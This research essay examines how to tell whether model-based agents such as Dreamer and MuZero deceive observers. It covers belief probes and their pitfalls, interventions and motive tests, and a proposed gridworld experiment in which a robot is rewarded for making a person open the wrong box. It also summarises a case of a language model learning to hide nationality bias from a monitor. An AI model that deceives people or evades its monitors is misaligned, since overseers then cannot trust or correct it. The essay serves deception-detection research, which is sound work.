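In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace found using first-order questions controlled answers to second-order questions 90% as well as answers to first-order ones. A subspace found using second-order questions worked equally well on both. The model therefore seems to store both levels of belief in the same place.

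But this store isn't specific to belief. In tests on several models, a subspace found using questions about beliefs also controlled answers to questions about reality, usually about 90% as effectively. The subspace holds a colour, and something else must determine whether the model gives it as Anna's belief or as the truth.

The researchers found this in a separate subspace at the end of the question, which they call a router. Copying the router's contents from a text about a belief switched the answer from the real colour to the believed one, without copying the other text's colour. In one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had their own router. The findings about nested beliefs each come from a single model, and Steele and colleagues call them preliminary.

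If a planning agent stored beliefs this way, a probe that recovered "red" could be reading a store that holds the person's belief at one moment and the key's real position at another. The experimenter would also have to find what marks the contents as the person's belief. In a language model, the question determines which of the two the router selects. A robot receives no question, so it is unclear what would determine the selection.

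The study also found that a model capable of tracking nested beliefs may not do so by default. Before instruction tuning, the 7B model gave the right second-order answer only 9% of the time and tended to give the real colour instead. After tuning, it was right 94% of the time. But the untuned model's accuracy rose to about 99% when the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

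These models could not gain reward by changing anyone's belief, and the nested examples stated Ben's belief, whereas a robot has to infer a person's belief from what that person could see. The models could make this inference at the first level. When the researchers changed which event a character saw, the answer about that character's belief changed in about 99% of cases. But the models still relied on a sentence stating what the character saw.

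### When influence gives an agent a reason to track beliefs

An agent that gains by influencing an observer won't necessarily learn what the observer believes, because it can benefit from the observer's false belief without benefiting from knowing that the observer holds it. Mon-Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent might still learn this, since influence gave their agents a use for information about their partners.

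Suppose the robot earns 1 for moving the key unseen, loses 1 for moving it while the person is watching, and gets 0 for leaving it alone. The person watches in a fraction $w$ of episodes. If the robot can't tell when the person is watching, the best it can do is always move the key, for an average of $1-2w$, or never move it, for 0. A robot that can tell moves the key only when the person is not watching and earns $1-w$. The value of knowing is therefore

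$$(1-w)-\max(1-2w,\,0)=\min(w,\,1-w).$$

| How often the person watches | Best reward without knowing | Reward with knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A robot whose trick almost always works gains very little by tracking what the person has seen, and so what they will believe. It can rely on a habit, much as Matiisen and colleagues' agents relied on their favourite landmarks. The signaller in the war game is an extreme case, because it does best by defending every time. An experimenter looking for predicted observer beliefs should therefore train the agent in situations where deception sometimes fails and the agent can tell when it will.

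Varying the observers may not be enough to make the robot represent their beliefs. If some people trust the robot's pointing and others expect it to mislead them, the robot only has to learn which kind of person it is facing. Because that trait is fixed, the robot could choose where to point without representing what the person believes about the key. For the belief itself to be useful, the observer should see different evidence across episodes, and the robot's best action should depend on what the observer concludes from it.

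Overcooked would be a good test of whether influence leads agents to track beliefs. Leroy-Stone proposes it as the main test for a Dreamer-style agent with a separate teammate component. An experimenter could add a partner who acts on what they last saw in the pot, then compare agents that can change what the partner sees with agents that can't. If influence matters for beliefs as it seems to for abilities, probes for the partner's belief should work better on the agents that can. The difference should be larger for MuZero than for Dreamer, because Dreamer can also learn about beliefs by predicting how people react.

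## Whether a successful probe shows that the agent holds the belief

Suppose an experimenter ran that Overcooked test and the probes recovered the partner's belief. The agent might have worked out what its partner believed. Or it might have stored only what happened and what the partner saw, and the probes computed the belief from those.

### What a linear probe can work out for itself

The robot and the key show when a probe can do this. Let $x_0$ be the box where the key started and $x_1$ the box where it is now, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. Let $w$ be 1 if the person was watching when the robot had the chance to move the key, and 0 if they were away. A person who saw where the key started will believe

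$$b=(1-w)\,x_0+w\,x_1.$$

If the key always starts in the red box, the person believes "blue" only if the robot moved the key while they were watching. A linear probe can compute this from two stored bits, the key's current box ($x_1$, which is 1 for blue) and whether the person watched ($w$, which is 1 if they did), because $x_1+w-1.5$ is positive only when both are 1. The probe would be right every time, even if the robot had never combined the two bits.

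If the starting box is random, no linear probe can compute the belief from the starting box, the present box and whether the person watched, when each is a separate bit. Suppose a probe gives these bits the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, adds a constant $c$, and answers "blue" when the total is positive. To be right whenever the robot moves the key, it would need

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{blue to red, person away:}&\quad \alpha+c>0\\
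\text{red to blue, person watching:}&\quad \beta+\gamma+c>0\\
\text{red to blue, person away:}&\quad \beta+c<0\\
\text{blue to red, person watching:}&\quad \alpha+\gamma+c<0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top two lines gives $\alpha+\beta+\gamma+2c>0$, and adding the bottom two gives $\alpha+\beta+\gamma+2c<0$. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe that is always right must use something else in the latent state.

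A linear probe can still come close. Suppose the robot moves the key in half of the episodes and the person watches in half, independently of each other and of the starting box. The accuracies are then:

| What the probe uses | Key not moved | Moved, person watching | Moved, person away | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present box only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Starting box only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
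| Best linear combination of the three bits | 100% | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| A stored belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Another combination, equally good overall, gets 100% when the person watches and 50% when they are away.)

A probe could reach 87% accuracy from the three bits alone, so this accuracy is not good evidence that the robot tracks beliefs.

Even a perfect linear probe might rely on combinations of features that the network formed by accident. If the latent state also has a bit for "watching, and the key is now in blue" and another for "watching, and the key started in blue", the probe can get the belief by adding the first to the bit for "the key started in blue" and subtracting the second. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a wide enough network with random weights makes all such pairwise combinations linearly readable, as long as few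 of its inputs are on at once.

Trained language models may do something similar. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that detected whether a text had exactly one of two unrelated features, such as beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". The model had no obvious use for this information. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach when the two features are only represented separately, but had low confidence in the result.

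Penalising large weights in the probe gives some protection against accidental combinations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that, in a small model, reading out an "exactly one" combination took much larger weights than reading out a plain feature. A penalised probe would therefore tend to favour the plain feature, and a belief it recovers despite a strong penalty is less likely to be an accident.

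### Episodes in which the person is wrong

A probe that reads only the key's true location scores 75% overall because the person is right about the location in three quarters of the episodes. If the person watched 90% of the time, the probe would score 95% and still be wrong in every false-belief episode.

Reporting accuracy separately for false-belief episodes would expose this probe, but not a probe that reads only the starting box, because that probe gets all of those episodes right. If the key always starts in the red box, a probe that always outputs "red" also gets them right. The experimenter should therefore randomise the starting box and report accuracy for every combination of starting box, whether the key moved, and whether the observer was watching.

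The episodes used to fit a probe also affect what it learns to detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models on a game in which they saw a secret bit and earned reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials alone could equally have learned the answer that the game called for, because the two were always the same on those trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

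On rival trials, where the two labels differ, the probe's AUROC for a version of Gemma-2-9B was 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. It was also fitted on about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement.

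A belief probe fitted only on episodes in which the person watches has the same problem. In false-belief episodes, the belief labels differ from the truth, but the truth may still affect the probe's readings even when these episodes are included. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), linear probes on two language models were biased towards the belief of an all-seeing observer.

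### Memorisation and probe size

A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising which word has which. They call the real accuracy minus the accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity:

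| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done so largely by memorising words. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably make probes more selective.

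*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. The random labels in a control task must depend on whatever the probe might memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), this was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so every state at the same position got the same random label. For the robot, the experimenter could randomly choose a box as the label for each room layout and use that label in every episode with that layout.

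A probe that passes such a test could still be computing the belief. A linear probe that adds $x_1$ and $w$ has little ability to memorise layouts, so it would be highly selective. Making the probe smaller doesn't help much either, because two hidden units are enough to compute the belief exactly, even with a random starting box:

$$b=\max(0,\;x_0-w)+\max(0,\;x_1+w-1).$$

Only a linear probe rules out this calculation, and it will miss a belief that the agent stores in a nonlinear form.

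A reversed rule would be a poor control, even though nobody would believe what it predicts and it is exactly as hard to compute as the real belief. Its label matches the present box when the person is away and the starting box when they are watching, so it always equals $x_0+x_1-b$. If the robot stored both boxes and the person's belief, a linear probe could recover the reversed label by subtraction, and the control would wrongly suggest that the robot had no special representation of the belief.

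*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that a representation may contain information about the control task even though the task's labels are random. The paper's own probe would have been the least selective of those compared if judged by the control task, but another test suggested the opposite.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much a probe can recover before the agent has learned anything. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied this check to a network that had learned to build molecules. Linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. For every property tested, the score from the untrained network was within 0.036 of the trained network's score or slightly higher. Only the trained network could build good molecules,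 so training had changed it, but the probes could not detect what it had learned.

A probe can succeed just because the network is wide. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden coordinates through networks with random weights. Linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the networks were about 100 units wide. However, how well a probe does on an untrained network depends on what it is probing for. When they probed an untrained vision model for the positions of figures in drawn scenes, the average $R^2$ was 0.41 for people and 0.17 for the smaller animals. An experimenter therefore needs to probe an untrained network for the observer's belief itself, not just for the key's location.

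Beating the untrained network doesn't show that the agent holds the belief, because training can also improve the agent's memory. An untrained recurrent network might forget the starting box within a few steps. If training taught the robot to remember it, a belief probe would improve even if the robot never modeled the person. To check for this, the experimenter can fit separate probes for the two boxes and for whether the person watched, then fit a linear probe to their outputs. The result suggests that the latent state contains more than these separate facts only if the belief probe is more accurate than the probe fitted to those outputs.

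Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest reversing the probe to measure how much of the variation in the latent state a quantity explains. In their simulation, two versions of a trained network both allowed perfect linear decoding, but the hidden coordinates explained 99% of the variation in one and 78% in the other. In a random network, they explained about 20%.

This test works better for a quantity that explains most of the variation in the latent state. A person's belief about one key would explain very little of it, whether or not the robot used that belief. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based tests underweight such quantities, and say that transfer tests detect them better.

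### New observers and new kinds of evidence

A transfer test applies a fitted probe to situations unlike those used for fitting. If those situations varied only in whether the person was in the room, the probe may have learned to combine the key's location with the person's presence. The experimenter can test it on a person who is in the room but facing away, or outside but watching through a camera. Success would rule out a dependence on presence, but the robot could still store a general bit for "the person can see the key".

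A more demanding test is to change the person's belief by telling them something. Suppose someone phones the person, who is still away, and truthfully says that the key is now in the blue box. The person now believes the key is in the blue box, but a record of where they last saw it would still contain "red". Suppose also that the robot has learned from other episodes that phone calls inform people. If the probe, which was fitted on episodes without calls, now gives "blue", the robot is probably storing more than a record of what the person saw.

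A probe normally loses some accuracy when it is tested on a new kind of input. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes for the figures' positions in one drawing style and tested them in another. The average correlation between the predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 with the trained vision model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 with the untrained one. The trained model's correlation was about 0.4 higher in both styles, so training had produced some structure that did not depend on the style.

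The experimenter should use the same probe for every observer. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of a prompt on one language model. A single probe, fitted only on ally trials, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each version, again only on ally trials, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080. Fitting a new probe for each observer could likewise create differences that the robot's latent states do not contain.

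A probe for beliefs can also transfer too well, to cases that involve no belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested language models on stories in which a person's belief or a photograph went out of date, and on Python programs in which a copied list kept its old values after the original changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) signalled that the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Other heads then retrieved the answer.

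Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. But an experimenter who finds a "belief" signal in the robot should also test the probe on an out-of-date photograph of the boxes. If the probe gives the same answer for the photograph as for the person, the robot may represent out-of-date information in general. The robot could still use this information to predict people, but the experimenter would have to show that the robot connects it to the person.

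### Changing the belief

An intervention can test whether the agent uses the information the probe has found. The experimenter could compare a Dreamer agent's latent states when the person believes "blue" with those when the person believes "red", matching everything else as closely as possible. They could then add the average difference, blue minus red, to the agent's latent state to push it towards "the person believes blue", and see where the imagined person walks.

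Sahin and colleagues included the random-direction control that Zhang's test on Atari world models lacked. They changed 22 attention heads and measured how much further this moved the model's preference towards the wrong answer than random changes of equal length did. For questions about beliefs, a direction taken from belief stories moved the preference by 20.9 logits (units of the model's preference between two answers), one from photograph stories by 23.2 and one from code by 15.6. Assigning the same changes to the wrong heads moved it by no more than 1. These directions therefore affect the model's preference more than random ones do, but the results for photograph stories and code show that they are not specific to beliefs.

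Pushing the robot's latent state towards "blue" might change its representation of where the key is or whether the person watched, instead of the belief itself. The experimenter can check this by applying the other probes after the change. Ehrlich and colleagues' belief swap in transformers is a good example to follow, because it replaced one belief and left the other unchanged.

Interventions are necessary because decodable information may have little effect on what an agent does. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared several world models on a task of pushing an object into place. For the four that trained properly, a linear probe for the physical state always had an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Likewise, a robot could have an accurate estimate of the person's belief but a planner that uses the estimate poorly.

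An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret unless the method has worked elsewhere. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model along a direction that a probe used. As a planned check of the method, the researchers steered at the point where the model gives its answer. The answer did not change in any of 400 cases, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable instead of concluding that the model did not use the information. For the robot, a similar check would be to change the key's location first and confirm that the decoded picture changes with it.

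### Why the agent should stay frozen

Some researchers test what a model knows by training it further on the quantity of interest, which can create or destroy the knowledge they are testing for. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with linear probes on frozen models that had learned to predict physical systems.

One model, a transformer with 109 million parameters, had learned to predict orbits. The researchers then tested how well each method recovered the gravitational force in 50 sets of orbits unlike those used for training:

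| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 |
| Small neural network on the frozen model | 0.88 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole model | 0.05 |

Someone who only retrained the whole model would have concluded that it had learned nothing about gravity. Internò and colleagues attribute the failure to the retraining data, in which the star's mass never varied. Retraining weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance but did not affect its encoding of mass. Retraining the robot only on episodes in which the person is away throughout might similarly make it stop tracking whether the person can see.

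In a simulation of exploding stars, retraining had the opposite effect. The models had not learned to predict the explosions well, and linear probes on the frozen models recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of only about 0.2. Retraining the whole model raised the correlation to 0.71, but the higher score reflected what the model learned during retraining. Retraining a Dreamer agent to report people's beliefs could similarly make it look as if it had always tracked them.

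The paper also counts small neural network probes on frozen models among the "invasive" methods, but the evidence against nonlinear probes is much weaker than the evidence for keeping the model frozen. A nonlinear probe may compute too much of the answer itself, but it does not alter the model, and in the orbit test it did almost as well as the linear probe.

### Standards for calling it a belief

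Passing these checks would show that the robot has information about the person's belief and uses it. It would not settle whether that information counts as the robot's own belief about what the person thinks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The paper is about beliefs that statements are true, but its standards also work for second-order beliefs, with some changes.

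Accuracy means that the probe's readings should be right where the model ought to know the answer. For the robot, these are the episodes where it has good evidence of what the person saw, including episodes where the person is wrong about the key. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe can also be accurate by detecting some other property that matches the labels in the episodes tested. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of probes that detected true statements with over 80% accuracy, but whose accuracy was only 40 to 60% once the data included statements with "not".

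Coherence means that the readings should be consistent with each other. The robot's average estimates of the person's probabilities for red and blue should add up to 1 if the person's own probabilities do. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the person having seen the key move from red to blue, and the person has no other way to find out, its average estimate of the person's probability for blue should also be 0.2. The requirement applies only to the robot's probabilities, so a robot that correctly expects a confused person to give 0.6 to each box is still coherent.

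Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a language model's beliefs should fit together over time. For the robot, the observer model gives a clear test. While the person is away and hears nothing, the probe's reading should stay the same even as the key moves.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. A belief probe should work for cups as well as keys, and for people the robot has not met. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard partly because a uniform representation is more useful to researchers, so failing it is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the belief. For example, a robot might track two people's beliefs equally well but store them differently.

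Use means that the representation should affect the model's behaviour as a belief would. Changing the robot's estimate from "the person believes red" to "the person believes blue" should change where the robot expects the person to look and whether it expects hiding the key to work, but not what it expects to find in the boxes. Herrmann and Levinstein think this standard is hard to test in language models because nobody knows the overall procedure that a model's beliefs would feed into. Testing it should be easier in a robot with a known reward and a world model that the experimenter can run.

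For judging deception, use is probably the most important of the four criteria. A latent state could contain an accurate, coherent and uniform record of what everyone has seen without the record affecting what the robot does.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Harding's standard that a representation must be able to be wrong. They consider it redundant for beliefs about what is true. For second-order beliefs it is a useful extra test, because the experimenter can use episodes in which the robot is wrong about what the person believes, such as those with the unnoticed window. A probe that correctly reported the person's belief in these episodes would be detecting something other than the robot's belief, perhaps an unintended clue in the observations.

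### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe is usually weak evidence that the agent has no estimate of the observer's belief. The agent may encode the estimate nonlinearly, or the experimenter may have used too few episodes, read the wrong part of the network or chosen labels from the wrong observer model. In Jayabahu's study, one linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations on which another scored far below chance, so the low score did not show that the language model had stopped representing the truth.

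Information can also affect an agent's behaviour even when probes recover little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer activations changed the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer.

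How much a failure should change our minds depends on how likely the probe was to succeed if the belief was there. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the robot does or does not store an estimate of the person's belief, and that a probe would succeed 10% of the time if it did not:

| Chance that the probe succeeds if the estimate is there | Probability of an estimate after a success | Probability of an estimate after a failure |
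|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If the weaker probe fails, there is still nearly a one in three chance that the agent has the estimate. To find out how sensitive a probe is, the experimenter could train a second agent of the same design with an added loss for predicting the person's belief, then probe it with the same number of episodes. The original failure is stronger evidence that the estimate is absent if the probe succeeds on the second agent, and only weak evidence if it fails there too. Even a success has limited value, because the added loss may make the belief easier to find than ordinary training would.

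Sometimes the experimenter can test without a probe whether the agent's latent state lacks information about the person's belief. They can give the agent two histories that differ only in whether the person was watching when the key moved. If the resulting latent states are identical, no probe could recover the person's belief from them. A MuZero agent would produce identical states if the histories differed only in frames too old to be included in its input. If the latent states differ, the agent has kept some trace of whether the person was watching, but it may not have used it to estimate what the person believes.

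## From a decoded belief to a judgement of deception

Suppose a probe has passed these checks and shows that the robot expects the person to come back believing the key is in the red box. That doesn't yet show deception, because an honest robot needs the same estimate to know when to correct someone.

The robot's own belief also has to differ from the one it expects the person to hold. If the robot wrongly thinks the key is in the red box and points there, it is mistaken, not deceptive. Its action must also change the predicted error $\varepsilon$, which stays the same for every action if the robot expects the person to be wrong whatever it does. An experimenter can check both conditions by comparing probe readings from two rollouts.

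The experimenter can't tell from the readings why the robot acted. A robot can predict an error of 1 if it moves the key and 0 if it leaves it, whether it moves the key to tidy up or to hide it. To call the robot deceptive, the experimenter has to show that it moved the key because the person would be wrong.

### Levels of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. Passive deception requires no particular action. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. Conditioned deception is an innate or learned response to circumstances, as when an opossum plays dead because it feels threatened. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.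 In complex or tactical deception, an agent acts because of the effect on someone else's mental state, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

The same behaviour can be conditioned or tactical. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. Continuing to whine at a clearly sceptical owner would suggest conditioning. Whether the whining is tactical depends partly on what the dog would do in other situations, which a single episode cannot show.

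Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or just acquired a habit of describing those applicants harshly.

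To label either case as strategic deception, a researcher has to say what the agent believed and what it wanted. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. Animals mostly want familiar things such as food and safety, so we can learn about their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we are often unsure about both beliefs and goals, and a model that says something false may be playing a role. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector.

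A robot in a gridworld is an easier case. It acts instead of talking, so it can't play a role in language, and the experimenter wrote its reward. But the robot may pursue something other than that reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin. The experimenter therefore needs evidence about the robot's goal as well as its beliefs.

### Habits and plans

It isn't obvious what it means for a Dreamer agent to act "because of" a predicted belief. Hafner and colleagues train the actor, the network that chooses actions, entirely on rollouts, but in the real environment the actor chooses without looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning and classifies every version of Dreamer up to DreamerV4 this way.

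Suppose the imagined person in the training rollouts kept going to the wrong box after the robot moved the key, and the resulting rewards taught the actor to move it. The predicted beliefs shaped the actor, but when the trained actor moves the key, it does not compute what the person will believe and may be responding only to a closed door. Similarly, a person might work out that a certain excuse satisfies their boss and later give it without thinking.

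Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing behaviour that responds to a cue in the environment from behaviour that depends on an inference about the target's state of mind. Neither requires planning at the moment of acting. On this view, a Dreamer agent could deceive tactically if its actor used an estimate of the person's belief already in the current latent state. This criterion seems better than requiring lookahead, which would rule out deception by any Dreamer agent, however closely its actions followed what people believed.

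MuZero searches before each move, so the beliefs it predicts during the search can affect which move it chooses. However, it can also choose a move without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that trained agents still played Atari games well when they followed the policy network alone, which suggests that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero's performance depends on search during the test, using eight tasks. They set the score of an untrained policy to 0% and that of full MuZero to 100%. Agents that searched during training but not during the test had a median score of 90.3%. Search during the test helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. But He and colleagues found that search did substantially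 better than the policy network alone in all three of their environments. The experimenter therefore has to check the particular agent by switching off its search. If the robot still moves the key just as often, it did not need to plan the deception at that moment.

Even when the search matters, the agent may have no "deception" signal. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without any internal feature for them. The program can find each one with a new search. A MuZero agent could mislead people in the same way, which is a good reason to look for the predicted belief and its effect on the choice instead of training a probe on examples labelled "deceptive".

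### Testing the motive

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests a test. If the robot moved the key to mislead the person, it should have no reason to move the key when the person is guaranteed to be wrong anyway.

Holding the person's belief at "red" would change nothing, because they will believe that whether or not the robot moves the key. The experimenter has to fix the error instead. In rollouts where the robot leaves the key in the red box, they change the imagined person's belief to "blue" and keep it there until the person opens a box. Suppose that moving the key costs 0.2, and that different robots have different reasons to move it:

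| What the robot earns | Move | Leave | Leave, with the person made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the person is wrong | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the key is in the blue box | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 for each of these | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first robot now prefers to leave the key. The second, which is tidying up, still moves it, and so does the third, even though misleading the person is one of its reasons.

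Ward and colleagues' full definition covers this case because it lets several outcomes count together. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. If the experimenter guarantees the third robot both of its rewards, leaving the key brings 1.2 and the robot stops moving it. Guaranteeing only one of the rewards does not stop the robot, so it intends both outcomes. A robot that keeps moving the key after the first test may therefore still be trying to mislead someone.

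For Dreamer, higher predicted rewards in the edited rollouts are evidence only about the world model, so the experimenter also has to retrain the actor. Dreamer's design makes this practical. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), DreamerV2's world model stays fixed while the actor learns, and a single GPU can simulate 2,500 rollouts in parallel.

The experimenter would freeze the world model and train copies of the actor and critic on the edited rollouts. The critic needs retraining because it estimates rewards beyond the end of each rollout. In the current Dreamer, the critic also learns from recorded episodes, and the experimenter should turn this off because it would keep teaching the critic that the person is right when the robot leaves the key. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained inside a frozen world model often do worse, so the experimenter should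 also train a second pair of copies on unedited rollouts and count only a difference between the two retrained actors as evidence.

If only the actor trained on the edited rollouts stops moving the key, the predicted error was one reason training favoured the move, but this does not show what the original actor responds to. To find out, the experimenter can freeze the original actor, edit the latent state it receives so that it encodes a different present belief for the person, and see whether the actor immediately chooses a different action.

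An experimenter could also test the world model's predictions without retraining. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, used its world model to plan each action. The experimenter could attach a similar planner to Dreamer's frozen world model and compare the planner's choices with and without the edit. If the planner and the original actor respond differently to the same situation, the actor may be following a habit that the model's predictions no longer support.

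For MuZero, the experimenter can edit the nodes that follow "leave" in the search tree and run the search again. But if the policy network gives "leave" a very low probability, the search may never explore it, as with the honest retreat in the war game. The edit would then have no effect, and the robot would appear to have no motive to mislead.

The remedy is to give the two actions equal prior probabilities at the root, in searches with and without the edit. The search then tries leaving the key in place within the first five simulations, even if moving it has a rescaled value of 0.9. Deeper in the tree, the search should keep the learned probabilities, because it often fails without them.

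### A proposed experiment

The experiment described here is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. It adapts an older test of what chimpanzees understand about each other. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) describes studies in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food. The subordinate got more food when it could see a piece that the dominant could not.

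*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) used a gridworld in which a learner had to take food only when a scripted dominant agent could not see it. In the proposal, the observer's belief depends on what they saw earlier as well as what they can see now.

A robot stands between a red box and a blue box in a 7-by-7 grid. The observer, who is also scripted, sees the key go into one of the boxes at random. The key then sometimes switches boxes, in or out of the observer's sight, and the robot always sees the switch. Next, the observer either stays to watch or leaves the room, and the robot can move the key to the other box or leave it. Finally, the observer opens the box where they last saw the key. The robot earns 1 if the observer opens the wrong box and loses 0.2 if it moves the key.

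| Observer when the robot has to choose | Reward for moving | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the key, away | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right about the key, watching | −0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong about the key, away | −0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong about the key, watching | −0.2 | 1 |

If the observer is already wrong, moving the key puts it in the box where they expect it. With all four cases equally common, a robot that makes the best choice every time averages 0.7. One that never moves the key averages 0.5, and one that moves it whenever the observer is away averages 0.4. The robot therefore does better by taking the observer's current belief into account than by just responding to a closed door.

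Episodes of at most 30 steps would fit in MuZero's 32-frame input. The observer should open a box within ten steps of the robot's choice, which would fall within Dreamer's 16-step rollouts. MuZero should train on ten-step rollouts instead of five-step ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not design MuZero for games with hidden information, such as poker, and using a scripted observer also avoids this limitation.

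At every step, the simulator records which box the observer believes the key is in and which box it is really in. The experimenter fits a separate probe to each record and validates both probes with the safeguards used for any belief probe. They then apply both probes to rollouts or search trees that begin with moving the key, and to others that begin with leaving it in place.

A camera on the wall sometimes shows an absent observer where the key is. During training, the camera is on only in episodes where the robot is locked away from the boxes. In the test, the camera is on and the robot is free to move the key, a combination held back from training. If the robot expects the observer to know where the key is, it should leave the key alone.

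MuZero's search could work this out when the situation arises, whereas Dreamer's actor would have to generalise from other situations. Failure would be only weak evidence against belief tracking. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tested a small recurrent network on similar tasks. The network was highly accurate when trained on the full variety of tasks but had trouble generalising.

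The experimenter also needs control robots whose motives are known. One of them should calculate the observer's belief by an explicit rule and use it to plan. In *Leveraging First Person Experience*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda started from a rule-based solution to a competitive gridworld and replaced its components with neural networks. An experimenter could do the same while keeping track of which component holds the belief.

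Sane and colleagues' agents also act on estimates of what others believe, but their results in complex games were sensitive to the quality of the critic, so a rule-based robot is a safer control. A second control robot should be rewarded for tidying the key into the blue box. Correcting the observer's error should change the rule-based robot's behaviour but not the tidying robot's. If the test misjudges either robot, its results for the learned agents deserve little weight.

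**Interventions.** The most useful case is the one in which the observer is right and away, because that is when a deceptive robot should move the key. The experimenter first changes the observer's present belief from right to wrong in the latent state, without letting the robot search or retraining it. A robot that uses this belief should now leave the key. Then comes the motive test, with retraining for Dreamer and a new search for MuZero. The main patterns of results would mean the following:

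| Moving raises the predicted error | Frozen policy responds to the changed belief | Guaranteeing the error changes the choice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tactical deception |
| Yes | No | Yes | In Dreamer, a habit learned from predicted beliefs; in MuZero, a plan, if the robot moves the key only when it searches |
| Yes | No | No | A side effect that the robot foresaw, as with tidying |
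| No | No | No | A rule that links visible cues to reward, or a probe that missed the estimate |

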